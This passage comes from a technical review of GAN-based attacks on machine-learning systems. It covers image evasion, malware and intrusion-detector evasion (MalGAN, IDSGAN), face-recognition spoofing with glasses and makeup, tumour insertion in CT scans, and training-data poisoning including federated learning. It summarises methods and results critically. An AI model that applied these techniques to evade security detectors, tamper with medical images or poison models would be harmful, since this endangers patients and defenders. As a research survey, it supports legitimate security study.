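|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step adversarial training | 8.0 / 7.2 / 18.7 | 4.6 / 6.0 / 3.0 | 16.0 / 14.3 | 13.1 / 7.6 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 6.3 / 5.8 / 13.5 | 4.2 / 3.2 / 2.2 | 14.3 / 13.9 | 10.3 / 8.4 |
| Iterative (PGD) adversarial training | 5.6 / 6.6 / 12.6 | 4.4 / 9.0 / 1.9 | 29.5 / 20.8 | 22.8 / 14.9 |

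AdvGAN has the highest success rate in 14 of the 15 cases; FGSM beats it against model B with iterative training. But the defences cut success rates from above 94% to mostly below 20%, so the defence matters far more than the choice of attack.

Xiao and colleagues made every image in this experiment against the original, undefended model and then tested it on the defended one, so the attacker did not know about the defence. They acknowledge that this is a weaker threat model. Plain PGD, run directly against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, cut its accuracy to 46%, leaving it wrong on 54% of images, while AdvGAN, run against an undefended Wide ResNet, fooled the defended version 20.8% of the time. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but knowing the defence probably helped the attacker more than using a GAN did. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*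 (2026) describes a cycle in which researchers propose a defence and others break it once they account for how it works.

### What the 92.76% measures

AdvGAN's most quoted result is 92.76%, which took first place among black-box attacks in a public contest on MNIST. This figure is the attacked network's accuracy, not the attack's success rate, so lower is better for the attacker. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), who ran the contest, explain the scoring in *mnist challenge*. They trained a network adversarially, published its architecture and training code but not its parameters, and asked for altered versions of the 10,000 test digits with no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The network classified 9,276 of AdvGAN's altered digits correctly and 724 incorrectly, an error rate of 7.24% that includes any digits it would have misread without the attack.

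The contest also offers a fairer comparison with iterative gradient attacks than the table above, which did not include PGD.

| Attack | Access | Accuracy the network kept |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, transferred from three adversarially trained copies | Black-box | 93.54% |
| AdvGAN | Black-box | 92.76% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | White-box | 92.52% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 random restarts | White-box | 89.62% |
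| AdvGAN (on a different network, see below) | Semi-white-box | 88.93% |
| Best entry by August 2021 | White-box | 88.00% |

Among black-box attacks, AdvGAN fooled the classifier on 78 more digits out of 10,000 than transferred PGD did. Its semi-white-box score comes from Xiao and colleagues, who used the organisers' public network, while the other rows refer to the secret one. On the public network, they measured 93.66% accuracy under PGD, nearly five points higher than under AdvGAN. Most of that gap may be due to poorly tuned PGD, because Madry and colleagues later reduced accuracy on the secret network to 89.62% by restarting PGD from 50 random points. By May 2018, a gradient attack by Samarth Gupta had reduced accuracy to 88.85%.

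### Starting from the target's own features

In *AdvGAN++* (2019), Mangla, Jandial and colleagues give the generator the target classifier's internal features instead of the image, reasoning that these features are easier to disturb than pixels. They pass the image through the target as far as its last convolutional layer and join the resulting features to a random vector, from which the generator produces the whole altered image. The loss has a GAN term, a term for the probability that the target still gives the correct class, and a term for the distance from the original image.

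Mangla and colleagues report that AdvGAN++ succeeds against undefended models 98.4% of the time on MNIST and 97.2% and 99.92% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.9%, 94.7% and 99.3% for AdvGAN. The advantage is less certain than these figures suggest, because Mangla and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success, while Xiao and colleagues aimed at a chosen class, which is harder. The 97.9% is also AdvGAN's result for model A, but the comparison is with model C, for which Xiao and colleagues reported 98.3%. In the results for defended models, the AdvGAN figures for ensemble and iterative training seem to be swapped. AdvGAN++ still leads in every row when this is corrected, for example by 32.3% to 29.5% on the iteratively trained ResNet.

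The generator uses features from the target model's layers, so the attacker also needs access to those layers for every new image. The contractor who returned the model after a week could therefore no longer use the attack.

### Searching near an image in latent space

Both designs alter an image directly. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, instead move the latent vector that a generator would need to produce it. They first train a WGAN on unlabelled images. Then they train a second network, an inverter I, that takes an image and estimates its latent vector. The attack looks for the nearest latent vector whose image gets a different answer:

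$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \lVert \tilde z - I(x) \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x)$$

The simple version of the search draws 5,000 random vectors in a narrow band around I(x), queries the target with the image generated from each, and widens the band by 0.01 if none changes the predicted label. It needs only these labels, so it works even on a random forest, which is made of decision trees and has no gradients. A person can describe the changes to the images. For example, dimming the vertical stroke of a 5 made one classifier read it as a 3, and giving a church a sharper roof changed its label to "tower".

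The search needs many queries. For LeNet, a small neural network, the average distance was 1.61, which would take 161 widenings and about 800,000 queries per image. A coarse-to-fine version ran about four times faster. Even so, the search needs far more queries than recent black-box attacks, which the NIST taxonomy puts at fewer than 1,000.

Zhao and colleagues give no success rate, and one would mean little because the search continues until the classifier's answer changes. The more important question is whether the image still shows the same digit. They assume it does if the move is small, and acknowledge that larger moves sometimes produce a different class. In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, people thought 71% of the images that fooled LeNet looked handwritten, and in 78% of comparisons they found the changes more natural than those of FGSM. Zhao and colleagues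 mainly wanted to measure robustness, and the distance is useful for that because fooling more accurate classifiers took larger moves.

### Images with no original

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) create adversarial examples without a starting image. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image that people and the classifier label differently. This includes both altered photographs and entirely synthetic images, such as a generated image of a handwritten digit.

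They train an AC-GAN on real images, choose a class s such as 3, draw a random latent vector v, and search near it for a z that minimises

$$\underbrace{-\log f(t \mid G(z, s))}_{\text{fool the target}} \; + \; a\,\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{m}\textstyle\sum_i \max(0,\, |z_i - v_i| - r)}_{\text{stay near } v} \; - \; b\,\underbrace{\log c(s \mid G(z, s))}_{\text{still look like class } s}$$

Here a and b are weights. The first term pushes the target model toward the wrong class t. The second term keeps each of the m latent coordinates within about r of its starting value, since otherwise every search might end at the same image. The last term pushes the AC-GAN's own classifier, c, to still classify the image as a 3. This cannot guarantee a realistic image, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, so Song and colleagues had five crowd workers label each image and took the majority vote.

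Certified defences show why it matters that a GAN can make an image without starting from an existing one. Such a defence comes with a proof that, for most images, no change below a given size can alter the classifier's answer. For one MNIST model, the proof limited attacks that change pixels by at most 0.1 to a success rate of 5.8%. Song and colleagues reached 88.8% with newly generated images. Their result is consistent with the proof, which covers only small changes to existing images.

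Adversarial training has the same gap. Against adversarially trained models, the attack succeeded 85.2% of the time on MNIST, 84.2% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 91.1% on CelebA (faces, classified by gender), compared with 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% for PGD. Song and colleagues warn that these figures are not directly comparable, because PGD was limited in how much it could change an image but was free to cause any error. The two rates also measure different things. The test on certified models counted only images that had already fooled the classifier, so 88.8% is the share of those images that people assigned to the intended class, and for the digit 1 that share was only 57.3%.

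A gradient attack with a larger ε can match the success rate, but the images look worse. Song and colleagues raised ε to 0.31 until PGD fooled another certified model 86.0% of the time, about as often as their own attack. Shown a real digit and a fake one, people picked out the fake 92.9% of the time for PGD and 76.8% for the GAN. The GAN's digits were more convincing, but people still did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The attacker also had the advantage of an AC-GAN trained on all available images, including the test set.

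### A surrogate without any data

Every attack so far needs real images. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, removed that requirement for training a surrogate. Their generator invents images from random vectors, the target model T labels them, and the surrogate S learns to give the same answers. The generator is rewarded when S and T disagree, so it keeps producing images from which the surrogate still has something to learn:

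$$\max_G \min_S \; d\big(T(G(z)),\, S(G(z))\big)$$

where d measures the difference between the two outputs. The surrogate takes the discriminator's place, and nothing in the objective asks whether an image looks real. Zhou and colleagues call the design a GAN, although it departs from the usual definition. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes the generated set as being as similar as possible to the target's training set, but no term in the objective asks for that either.

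A generator that makes training images for a surrogate model may produce only a few classes. To prevent this, Zhou and colleagues gave the generator a separate branch for each class and a loss that rewards images the target model assigns to the intended class. Training with that loss would require the target's gradients, so they used the surrogate's instead, which become a better substitute as the surrogate improves. Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker runs an ordinary gradient attack on it and uses the resulting images against the target.

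On MNIST, a surrogate trained with access to confidence scores reached 97.8% accuracy. An iterative gradient attack on it fooled the target 96.4% of the time, compared with 85.7% when the surrogate had trained on the target's own data. When the surrogate was trained with access to labels only, the rate was 64.6%. The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. The surrogate was only 25% accurate, where guessing would give 10%, yet the same iterative attack succeeded 59.7% of the time. The attack succeeded 93.1% of the time with a surrogate whose architecture resembled the target's, but FGSM on that surrogate succeeded only 6.9% of the time.

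Zhou and colleagues also report a 98.35% success rate against a model on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. They had deployed the model themselves, using the example digit classifier from an Azure tutorial, and it was only 91.9% accurate before the attack. Training the surrogate took 20 million queries. Another attack, which queries the target separately for each image, always succeeded and needed about 671 queries per image, so the surrogate needs fewer queries only when attacking more than roughly 30,000 images.

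Later work made the surrogates much better. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) describes how two methods from 2021, MAZE and DFME, estimated the target's gradients by querying slightly changed inputs, which took many queries. Newer methods train several surrogates and have the generator look for images on which they disagree. When two surrogates disagree, at least one must be wrong about the target, and the attacker can detect this without querying the target. The paper's own method, MetaDFME, reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 10 million label-only queries, against 95.6% for the target. It also reduced the problem that an attacker with no real data cannot tell when to stop. With an earlier method, stopping at 7.4 million queries gave a surrogate with 51.4% accuracy, while stopping at 8.8 million gave 74.1%.

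Nguyen and colleagues measured how well the surrogate performed the target's task but did not test evasion. The CIFAR-10 results in DaST suggest that a more accurate surrogate may not make attacks proportionally more effective. Nguyen and colleagues think attackers can easily avoid query limits by spreading queries over several accounts. They describe a more promising defence, which is to monitor for the noisy inputs these generators tend to produce and then return misleading answers.

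### Does the GAN help?

A generator clearly saves time if there are enough images to alter. Suppose training it takes an hour. The slow optimisation attack needs more than 10 seconds per image, so the generator makes up its training time after about 330 images. A 100-step PGD attack should take around 100 times as long as FGSM, or 6 seconds per 1,000 images, so the generator would have to alter some 600,000 images to make up the hour. Few attackers would need that many, but someone generating examples for adversarial training might, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that use.

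The evidence that GANs succeed more often within a fixed limit on perturbation size is weak, because a well-run gradient attack does about as well against adversarially trained models. How often the images transfer between models varies widely. Images that AdvGAN++ made against a Wide ResNet fooled a ResNet 89.4% of the time, but only 48.2% transferred in the other direction. On MNIST, the transfer rate between two models was 20.2%. Song and colleagues' unrestricted images lowered an ordinary ResNet's accuracy on MNIST from 99.3% to 92.7%, or to 73.8% with a little added noise.

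Gradient attacks alone cannot invent a plausible image or make up for missing data. GANs can do both, but diffusion models now compete with them. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, finds that attacks using diffusion models or other pretrained generators tend to produce more natural-looking changes while remaining effective. The attack in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) uses a diffusion model to make training images for a surrogate. It queries the target with them in a single pass, without the long exchange between generator and target that DaST needs. GANs are still faster, which matters when the attacker needs many altered images.

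## What changes when the altered input must still work in the world?

The image attacks described so far produce a grid of pixel values, and any such grid is a valid image. But changing a few bytes of malicious software to get it past a detector may make it crash. Malicious network traffic must still reach its destination and do its damage, and a person standing in front of a camera cannot edit the pixels it records.

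Many security detectors examine a list of numbers that describes an object, called a feature vector, rather than the object itself. An attacker who works in feature space, changing only these numbers, may find a vector that the detector accepts. The attacker must then build a real object that matches the vector, which may be impossible. For example, the vector might describe a program that writes to a file without opening it.

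### Malware that may only gain features

*Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) introduced MalGAN, which disguises malicious programs. It represents each program by 160 yes-or-no features, each for whether the program calls a certain system function. Removing a call could break the program, so MalGAN only adds calls.

The generator takes the program's feature vector m and a random vector z, and returns a vector o with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature. Rounding o gives the calls to add, and the altered vector is

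$$m' = m \;\text{OR}\; \text{round}(o)$$

If m is (1, 0, 0, 1) and o is (0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.6), rounding o gives (0, 1, 0, 1) and m′ is (1, 1, 0, 1). The program keeps its two original calls and gains a third. Rounding would block the gradient, so during training the generator's output is max(m, o) instead, which lets the gradient through only for features the program lacks.

A surrogate detector D takes the discriminator's place. It learns to copy the target's verdicts, "malicious" or "benign", on altered malware and on ordinary programs, while the generator trains to lower

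$$\mathbb{E}_{m,z}\,\log D(\max(m, o))$$

where D is the surrogate's estimate of the probability that the program is malicious. AdvGAN's dynamic distillation later used much the same alternation. Nothing in this objective limits the number of added calls or requires the result to resemble a real benign program.

Hu and Tan tested MalGAN against six types of detector, using 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware. When MalGAN and the detector were trained on the same programs, detection of unseen malware fell from 92–96% to at most 0.19%. When they were trained on different programs, the highest detection rate after the attack was 2.11%, for a decision tree.

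The GAN seems to have made a real difference. When a gradient method guided by a surrogate added one feature at a time instead, a random forest still detected 91% of the altered test malware. Retraining the surrogate on the altered samples reduced detection to 46% on the training malware but only to 90% on the test malware. However, Hu and Tan tried only this one gradient method.

### Three objections to MalGAN

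MalGAN's attacker knows nothing about the target's parameters but knows which features it uses. Hu and Tan argue that an attacker could discover the type of feature by submitting test programs. However, an attacker who learns that a detector uses system calls still doesn't know which 160 it uses. Kawai and colleagues therefore proposed an improved version. According to *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023), its generator and detector use different lists of calls. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) adds that the original MalGAN imports the detector into the attacker's own training, which is inconvenient for a real attacker.

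A more serious objection is that Hu and Tan measured detection rates on feature vectors and did not build the matching programs to check that they still ran and did harm. Adding a call is safer than removing one, but if the detector watches the program's behaviour, the added call has to run without disturbing anything. PDF files are harder still because some of their features depend on one another, so an attacker cannot set each one freely. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Malware Detection* (Dunmore et al., 2023) describes an attack, fvGAN, that had to allow for this. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* also covers GAPGAN, which generates bytes instead of feature vectors and appends them to the end of the program file. The original contents stay in place so that the program still works.

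Retraining the detector helps only for a time. Hu and Tan retrained a random forest on MalGAN's output, and it then detected every altered sample. But when they retrained MalGAN, detection fell to zero within one epoch, or pass through the training data. The same thing happened in all ten rounds. Hu and Tan conclude that detectors based on machine learning can hardly work in this situation, but their experiment doesn't limit how many verdicts the attacker can get from the detector. Given the size of the dataset, one epoch would need verdicts on roughly 32,000 altered malware samples. An attacker with a copy of the antivirus software could collect these unnoticed, but a company that runs the detector on its own servers might notice the queries.

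The add-only rule also suggests a defence. If adding a feature can never lower a detector's estimate that a program is malicious, adding features cannot help malware evade the detector. Such a detector would have to ignore signs that a program is benign, which would probably make it somewhat less accurate.

### Network traffic

*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) uses a similar design, based on the WGAN, against systems that detect network intrusions. It uses NSL-KDD, a benchmark that summarises each connection in 41 features. The generator may change only the features that Lin and colleagues consider unnecessary to the attack, and the critic learns from the detector's classifications.

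Seven detectors caught between 73% and 85% of the original records of denial-of-service attacks, which try to overload a service, but at most 1.6% after IDSGAN altered them. The results for intruders seeking unauthorised access are weak evidence of IDSGAN's effect, because no detector caught more than 12.7% of those intruders' original records.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test IDSGAN on raw traffic, and some of its changes would be hard to carry out. In denial-of-service attacks, the generator may alter features that summarise the last 100 connections, including how many went to the same host, but an attacker flooding that host cannot choose this number freely.

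In their second experiment, they limited this freedom by fixing 12 more features. A nearest-neighbour detector then caught 71.0% of the altered denial-of-service records, up from 0.9% and not far below the 77.2% it caught without any attack. A naive Bayes detector still caught only 0.6%.

### Glasses that fool a face recogniser

A fraudster at a hospital check-in desk cannot add noise to the camera's image but can wear glasses. Wiyatno and colleagues describe earlier work in which Sharif and colleagues used gradient descent to design patterned frames that they could print and wear. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) then used a GAN because they could not write a formula for "looks like ordinary glasses". The discriminator learned this from 16,680 images of frame patterns.

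Sharif and colleagues' generator, a DCGAN, turns 25 random numbers into a pattern for the frames. It trains on gradients from the discriminator and the face recogniser, with three times as much weight on the recogniser's. The attack needs white-box access to compute the recogniser's gradient. So that the attack would work in the physical world, they restricted the training patterns to printable colours and trained on photographs of the wearer in different poses and, in a separate experiment, under different lighting.

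The glasses were tested on four recognisers, first added digitally to photographs and then worn on film by three members of the team. "Dodging" means the recogniser fails to identify the wearer, and "impersonation" means it identifies the wearer as a person the attacker chose.

| Test | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Added to photographs digitally | 100% of attempts | 88–100% of attempts |
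| Printed and worn | 97% of video frames | 68% of video frames |
| Printed and worn, counting only confident matches | not reported | 37% of video frames |

The last row is the fairest comparison for impersonation, because the digital test also required high confidence. Even this figure overstates the attack's success, because when the glasses failed to impersonate one person, Sharif and colleagues tried another. They needed 22 targets to get the 12 results in the average, and one of those 12 fooled the recogniser in only 3% of frames. Still, if a system opens a door at the first confident match, one confident error is enough to open it.

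The wearer was also filmed in a windowless room, at a fixed distance and with a neutral expression. Against two of the recognisers, turning the head ten degrees from the camera roughly halved the odds of success. An attacker without access to the recogniser would do worse. Between 20% and 52% of the worn glasses' successful dodges also worked on a recogniser with a different architecture.

The older gradient method had a 67% success rate for dodging and less than half the GAN's rate for impersonation, although some of the GAN's advantage may come from the extra preparation for changes in pose. The GAN's glasses also looked more ordinary. The 301 participants in a study judged 45% of its printable patterns to be real designs, compared with 34% for the older method and 61% for actual designs.

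Sharif and colleagues also trained a separate network to detect attacks, and it made no errors in its initial test. After they also trained the generator against the detector, the digital attack succeeded about as often as before, though the glasses became slightly easier to recognise as fake.

### Makeup and commercial recognition services

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Protecting Facial Privacy*, use evasion to protect people. Their system, AMT-GAN, alters a photograph before its owner posts it online, so that an unauthorised face recogniser matches it to someone else. The photograph must still look natural and recognisable to friends, so AMT-GAN puts the changes into makeup copied from a reference photograph. The altered photograph does not have to survive printing or filming.

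Let G(x, y) be the face x wearing the makeup from y. A cycle-consistency loss would normally check that G can restore the original makeup and get x back. Here the two goals conflict, because a change that confuses a face recogniser can also confuse G on the return trip. Hu and colleagues add a network H that removes the adversarial signal while keeping the visible makeup, and they penalise

$$\lVert H(G(H(G(x, y)),\, x)) - x \rVert_1$$

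From the innermost step outward, G applies the makeup, H cleans the result, G restores the original look, and H cleans it again before the comparison with x. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) had already linked cycle consistency to adversarial examples. It describes training CycleGAN as training a generator of adversarial examples, because one network can hide details in an image for the other to recover.

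Hu and colleagues trained AMT-GAN against three face recognisers at a time and tested it on a fourth. On 1,000 celebrity photographs, it succeeded 77.0% of the time against one recogniser but only 16.6% against another, FaceNet. It had the highest success rate in four of the eight combinations of dataset and recogniser. TIP-IM, an earlier method that does not use makeup, clearly beat it against FaceNet on both datasets, succeeding 40.7% of the time on the celebrity photographs.

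Hu and colleagues report how confident commercial services were, on average, that an altered photograph showed the chosen other person. On Face++, the average was 64.6 for AMT-GAN, only slightly above the 62.0 for the next-best method. On Aliyun, the averages were 53.5 and 32.4. These averages do not show how many photographs a service would accept as a match, although the paper's summary uses the term "attack success rate" for AMT-GAN's higher results on these services.

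AMT-GAN works better on photographs of women, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the gender imbalance in the makeup dataset. *PrivacyGAN* (2023) notes that some people would not want to post photographs of themselves in makeup, and that AMT-GAN may fail when the face is hard to make out. *DiffAM* (2024) keeps the adversarial makeup but replaces the GAN with a diffusion model.

### Tumours added to and removed from scans

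*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) altered three-dimensional CT scans of the lungs. It used two conditional GANs, one trained on tissue with large nodules, which can be cancerous, and the other on tissue with only tiny benign ones. Each learned to fill in a blanked-out cube to match the surrounding tissue, so the first can add a tumour and the second can replace one with healthy-looking tissue.

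The generators never train against a detection model, so the attacker needs access to the scans but not to the model. This also makes CT-GAN an unusual form of evasion. A model that reports cancer in a scan with an added tumour has classified the image correctly, but the result is wrong for the patient, so a more robust classifier would not solve the problem. Mirsky and colleagues recommend encrypting scans sent over the hospital network. One supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that this was not common practice.

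Three radiologists who did not know that CT-GAN had altered the scans diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and found no cancer in 94% of those with removed tumours. After being warned, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the addition cases and 87% of the removal cases, though this second trial had only five scans of each kind. Mirsky and colleagues state that the detection model, which had won a major lung-cancer competition in 2017, misdiagnosed every patient whose scan was altered, but their detailed counts show that it still found cancer in four of the 30 removal cases.

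They also tested whether the attack needed a GAN. A program simply pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, and a radiologist looking for fakes identified all ten, but also called three of ten authentic scans fake. The pasted tumours cut across airways and did not match the noise around them. Only one radiologist took part, and had earlier spotted a telltale pattern in some of CT-GAN's output, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the GAN matters.

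### Attacks that use CycleGAN itself

AMT-GAN uses CycleGAN's loss but has one generator for both directions instead of CycleGAN's two. Mirsky and colleagues tried CycleGAN and found it could not add realistic cancer to three-dimensional scans.

In *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018) used CycleGAN to translate healthy mammograms into cancerous ones and back. They tested the results on three radiologists, not on a detection model. They measured the chance that a reader rates a random cancer image as more suspicious than a random healthy one, where guessing gives 0.5. At 256 × 256 pixels, the alterations lowered one radiologist's score from 0.85 to 0.63 and left the other two unaffected. At 512 × 408 pixels, all three scored lower on altered images (0.59 to 0.69) than on originals (0.77 to 0.84), but the radiologists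 could now tell which images were altered almost every time. Becker and colleagues attribute this to artefacts that are more visible at higher resolution. The radiologists had also learned what artefacts to expect before this second test, so resolution may not be the whole explanation. Clinical mammograms have about a hundred times as many pixels as the test images.

*Dopple-ganging up on Facial Recognition Systems* (Chick, 2020) describes work at the security company McAfee that combined CycleGAN with an open-source version of FaceNet. The team wanted to make a passport photograph that a human official would take for an accomplice but the recogniser would match to the attacker. Because the attack alters the stored photograph, the attacker can face the camera undisguised. The team trained the generator on 1,500 images of each of two people, and Chick reports high success with white-box and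 gray-box access. The team had no access to a real passport scanner, so it used an ordinary camera.

Two other designs alter images but include no physical test. *CAGFuzz* (2019) uses CycleGAN to generate test images that expose errors in a classifier. *Cycle-Consistent Adversarial GAN* (2019) adapts CycleGAN's two-way design to clean and adversarial images, so that one generator carries out the attack and the other tries to undo it. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020) also uses CycleGAN, but to create the trigger for a backdoor, which makes it a poisoning attack.

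## How does a GAN corrupt the training of a model?

Poisoning changes what a model learns, whereas evasion leaves the model unchanged. Very little poison can be enough to corrupt a simple model. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between classes. A single added training point raised its error on handwritten digits to between 15% and 20%.

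Finding the best points is slow, because the attacker has to solve one problem inside another:

$$\max_P \; L_{\text{clean}}(\theta^*(P)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\, T \cup P)$$

Here T is the genuine training set, P is the poison, and θ*(P) is the victim's parameters after training on both. To evaluate one candidate P, the attacker must work out the result of a full training run. The poison points found this way also tend to lie far from the genuine data, so a filter can remove them.

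A generator helps with the first problem because it makes poison in bulk. In 2017, Yang and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input, as the generator and replaced the discriminator with the target model. Ramirez and colleagues report that this generator produced poison up to 239 times faster than a direct gradient method. However, the design did nothing to make the poison hard to notice.

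### pGAN: damage against detectability

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, added a discriminator for that purpose. Their pGAN has three players: a generator G, a discriminator D and a classifier C that stands in for the target model. The attacker picks a class to poison, such as the digit 5, and G makes images that will enter the training set with that label. The objective is

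$$\min_G \max_{D,\,C} \;\; \alpha \, V(D,G) \; - \; (1-\alpha)\Big[\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\, \ell_C(G(z)) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_x\, \ell_C(x)\Big]$$

V is the usual GAN objective, computed on the poisoned class only. The bracket is C's training loss on a mixture of poison and genuine data, where λ is the share of poison. C learns to lower that loss, while G learns both to raise it and to produce samples that D classifies as genuine. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between G's two objectives.

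Three invented candidates, all labelled 5, illustrate the effect of α. In practice G is trained to increase log D, as in an ordinary GAN, so, ignoring λ, it is trained to maximize α log D + (1 − α) × loss for each candidate.

| Candidate labelled 5 | D's score | C's probability of "5" | Value at α = 1 | Value at α = 0.5 | Value at α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing 5 | 0.5 | 0.98 | **−0.69** | −0.34 | 0.02 |
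| A 5 with traits of a 3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | −1.20 | **0.00** | 1.20 |
| A plain 3 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −6.91 | −1.15 | **4.61** |

At α = 1, the classifier C has no influence on the generator G, and pGAN becomes an ordinary conditional GAN whose output is realistic, correctly labelled and nearly harmless. At α = 0, the discriminator has no influence, and G produces the images that C is least likely to classify as a 5. The useful attacks use values in between, which produce ambiguous images that shift the boundary between 3 and 5.

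Muñoz-González and colleagues saw the same pattern with two overlapping clouds of points and a linear classifier. At α = 1, the poisoned points covered the cloud whose label they carried. At α = 0.2, they were nearer the overlap but still close to genuine points. At α = 0, they were far from the overlap, where they did the most damage and would have been easiest to detect.

An attacker wants the finished model to fail on clean data, but this design rewards G when C has a high loss on the poison itself. High loss on the poison usually goes with failure on clean data, since a point that C cannot fit has a large effect on its decision boundary, though the objective doesn't guarantee it.

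The main experiment used only two MNIST digits, 3 and 5, with 500 training images of each. The poison replaced genuine 5s. With α = 0.1, the classifier's error rose from 2.5% to more than 12% when 40% of the training set was poison, which meant that 400 of the 500 images labelled 5 were fake. That is a modest increase for so much poison. The attack did even less damage on two kinds of shoe from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

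The evidence on stealth is better. The defender had 500 trusted images of each class and used them to filter out outliers, at thresholds that discarded 5% or 10% of the genuine data. For every α of 0.1 or more, the filter removed a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images. Muñoz-González and colleagues explain that the generator gives little weight to rare, odd-looking examples, which are the ones an outlier filter removes.

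They also compared pGAN with label flipping, which gives real images false labels and needs no generator. To make the false labels harder to notice, they flipped only the labels of images nearest to the other class. pGAN did more damage and raised only one kind of error, while label flipping raised both. They expect unrestricted label flipping to do more damage than pGAN when nobody filters the data.

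An attacker who wants to cause one specific error needs less poison. In a ten-digit classifier trained on 10,000 images, 4% poison raised the share of 3s misclassified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while overall error barely changed. Those 400 images would still make up around 40% of everything labelled 5, if they replaced genuine images as before. In all these experiments, the attacker knows the training data and the model and controls the labels. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this unrealistic in most cases but useful for studying the worst case.

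### Hidden features and fake customers

DeepPoison, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, uses a generator to hide features of a target person in existing training photographs of other people. One discriminator keeps the changes small, and a second, which stands in for the target model, checks that the poison works. On two sets of face photographs, the attack succeeded up to 91.74% of the time with 7% of the training samples poisoned. After training, an unaltered photograph is enough to cause the error, so the attacker would not need a trigger such as special glasses or control over what the camera sees.

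Recommender systems are easier to reach, because they learn from customers' ratings and almost anyone can open an account. Older attacks promote a product by creating fake customers who give it top marks and rate other things at random, a pattern that detectors can now find. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (2020) introduced AUSH, a GAN-based method that starts from real customers' profiles. It keeps some of their ratings, has a generator fill in others, and adds the top mark for the promoted product, while a discriminator compares the result with genuine profiles. The paper reports that AUSH had a noticeable effect on both older and deep-learning recommenders, and that a leading detector missed nearly all the fake profiles. Ratings are easier to fake than images because they only have to pass statistical tests, since nobody can tell a fake list of ratings by looking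 at it.

### PoisonGAN: poison from data the client never had

In federated learning, a malicious client can train on any data it likes without anyone else seeing the data, but it may lack the data it needs for its attack. For example, a hospital might want the shared recogniser to misidentify patient 17 as patient 4 but have no photographs of patient 17.

*PoisonGAN* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by adapting an earlier attack in which a participant uses a GAN to see what other participants' data look like. The client goes through four steps:

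1. It takes part honestly at first, so that the shared model learns from everyone's data.
2. Whenever a new global model arrives, it uses a copy as the discriminator and trains a generator to make samples that the model assigns to the missing class.
3. It gives those samples a false label, or adds a backdoor trigger to them.
4. It trains on them and scales up the resulting update before sending it.

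The server thus gives the attacker a better discriminator every round. To offset the averaging, an attacking hospital whose data give it a tenth of the weight in the average can multiply its update by ten. In the 2019 forerunner, *Poisoning attack in federated learning using generative adversarial nets*, the shared model ended up more than 80% accurate on both its intended task and the attacker's.

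The attack depends on this multiplication, which a server can limit by capping the length of every update, as it would for user-level differential privacy. The cap cuts the hospital's influence back to about a tenth.

### VagueGAN: a generator that stops short

Label flipping leaves traces in an update even without scaling, because the client has trained on images that contradict their labels. *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024) presents a defence and an attack, VagueGAN, which is meant to avoid such traces. The client trains a GAN on its own data, but a suppression factor in the loss weakens the discriminator's feedback, which normally pushes the generator to remove every flaw it can. Some flaws therefore remain, and the samples keep the main features of real images but carry noise that makes them bad training data.

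The attacker can use this factor to set how vague the samples are, so it has much the same role as α in pGAN. However, pGAN's generator is trained to produce points that mislead a classifier, while VagueGAN has no classifier and relies on poor data being generally harmful. VagueGAN therefore suits an attacker who wants to make the shared model worse overall and doesn't need to control which errors it makes.

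### PoiCGAN: a generator that flips labels by itself

Liu and colleagues use a conditional GAN to poison a shared model that inspects industrial surfaces. The attacker wants the model to mistake one class for another, for example scratches for patches, while classifying everything else correctly.

A conditional GAN learns what belongs with each label from the pairs it is given. PoiCGAN supplies some false pairs:

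| Image shown to the discriminator | Label shown with it | Verdict it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Real scratch | "patches" | real |
| Real image of any other class | its own label | real |
| Generated image | "patches" | fake |

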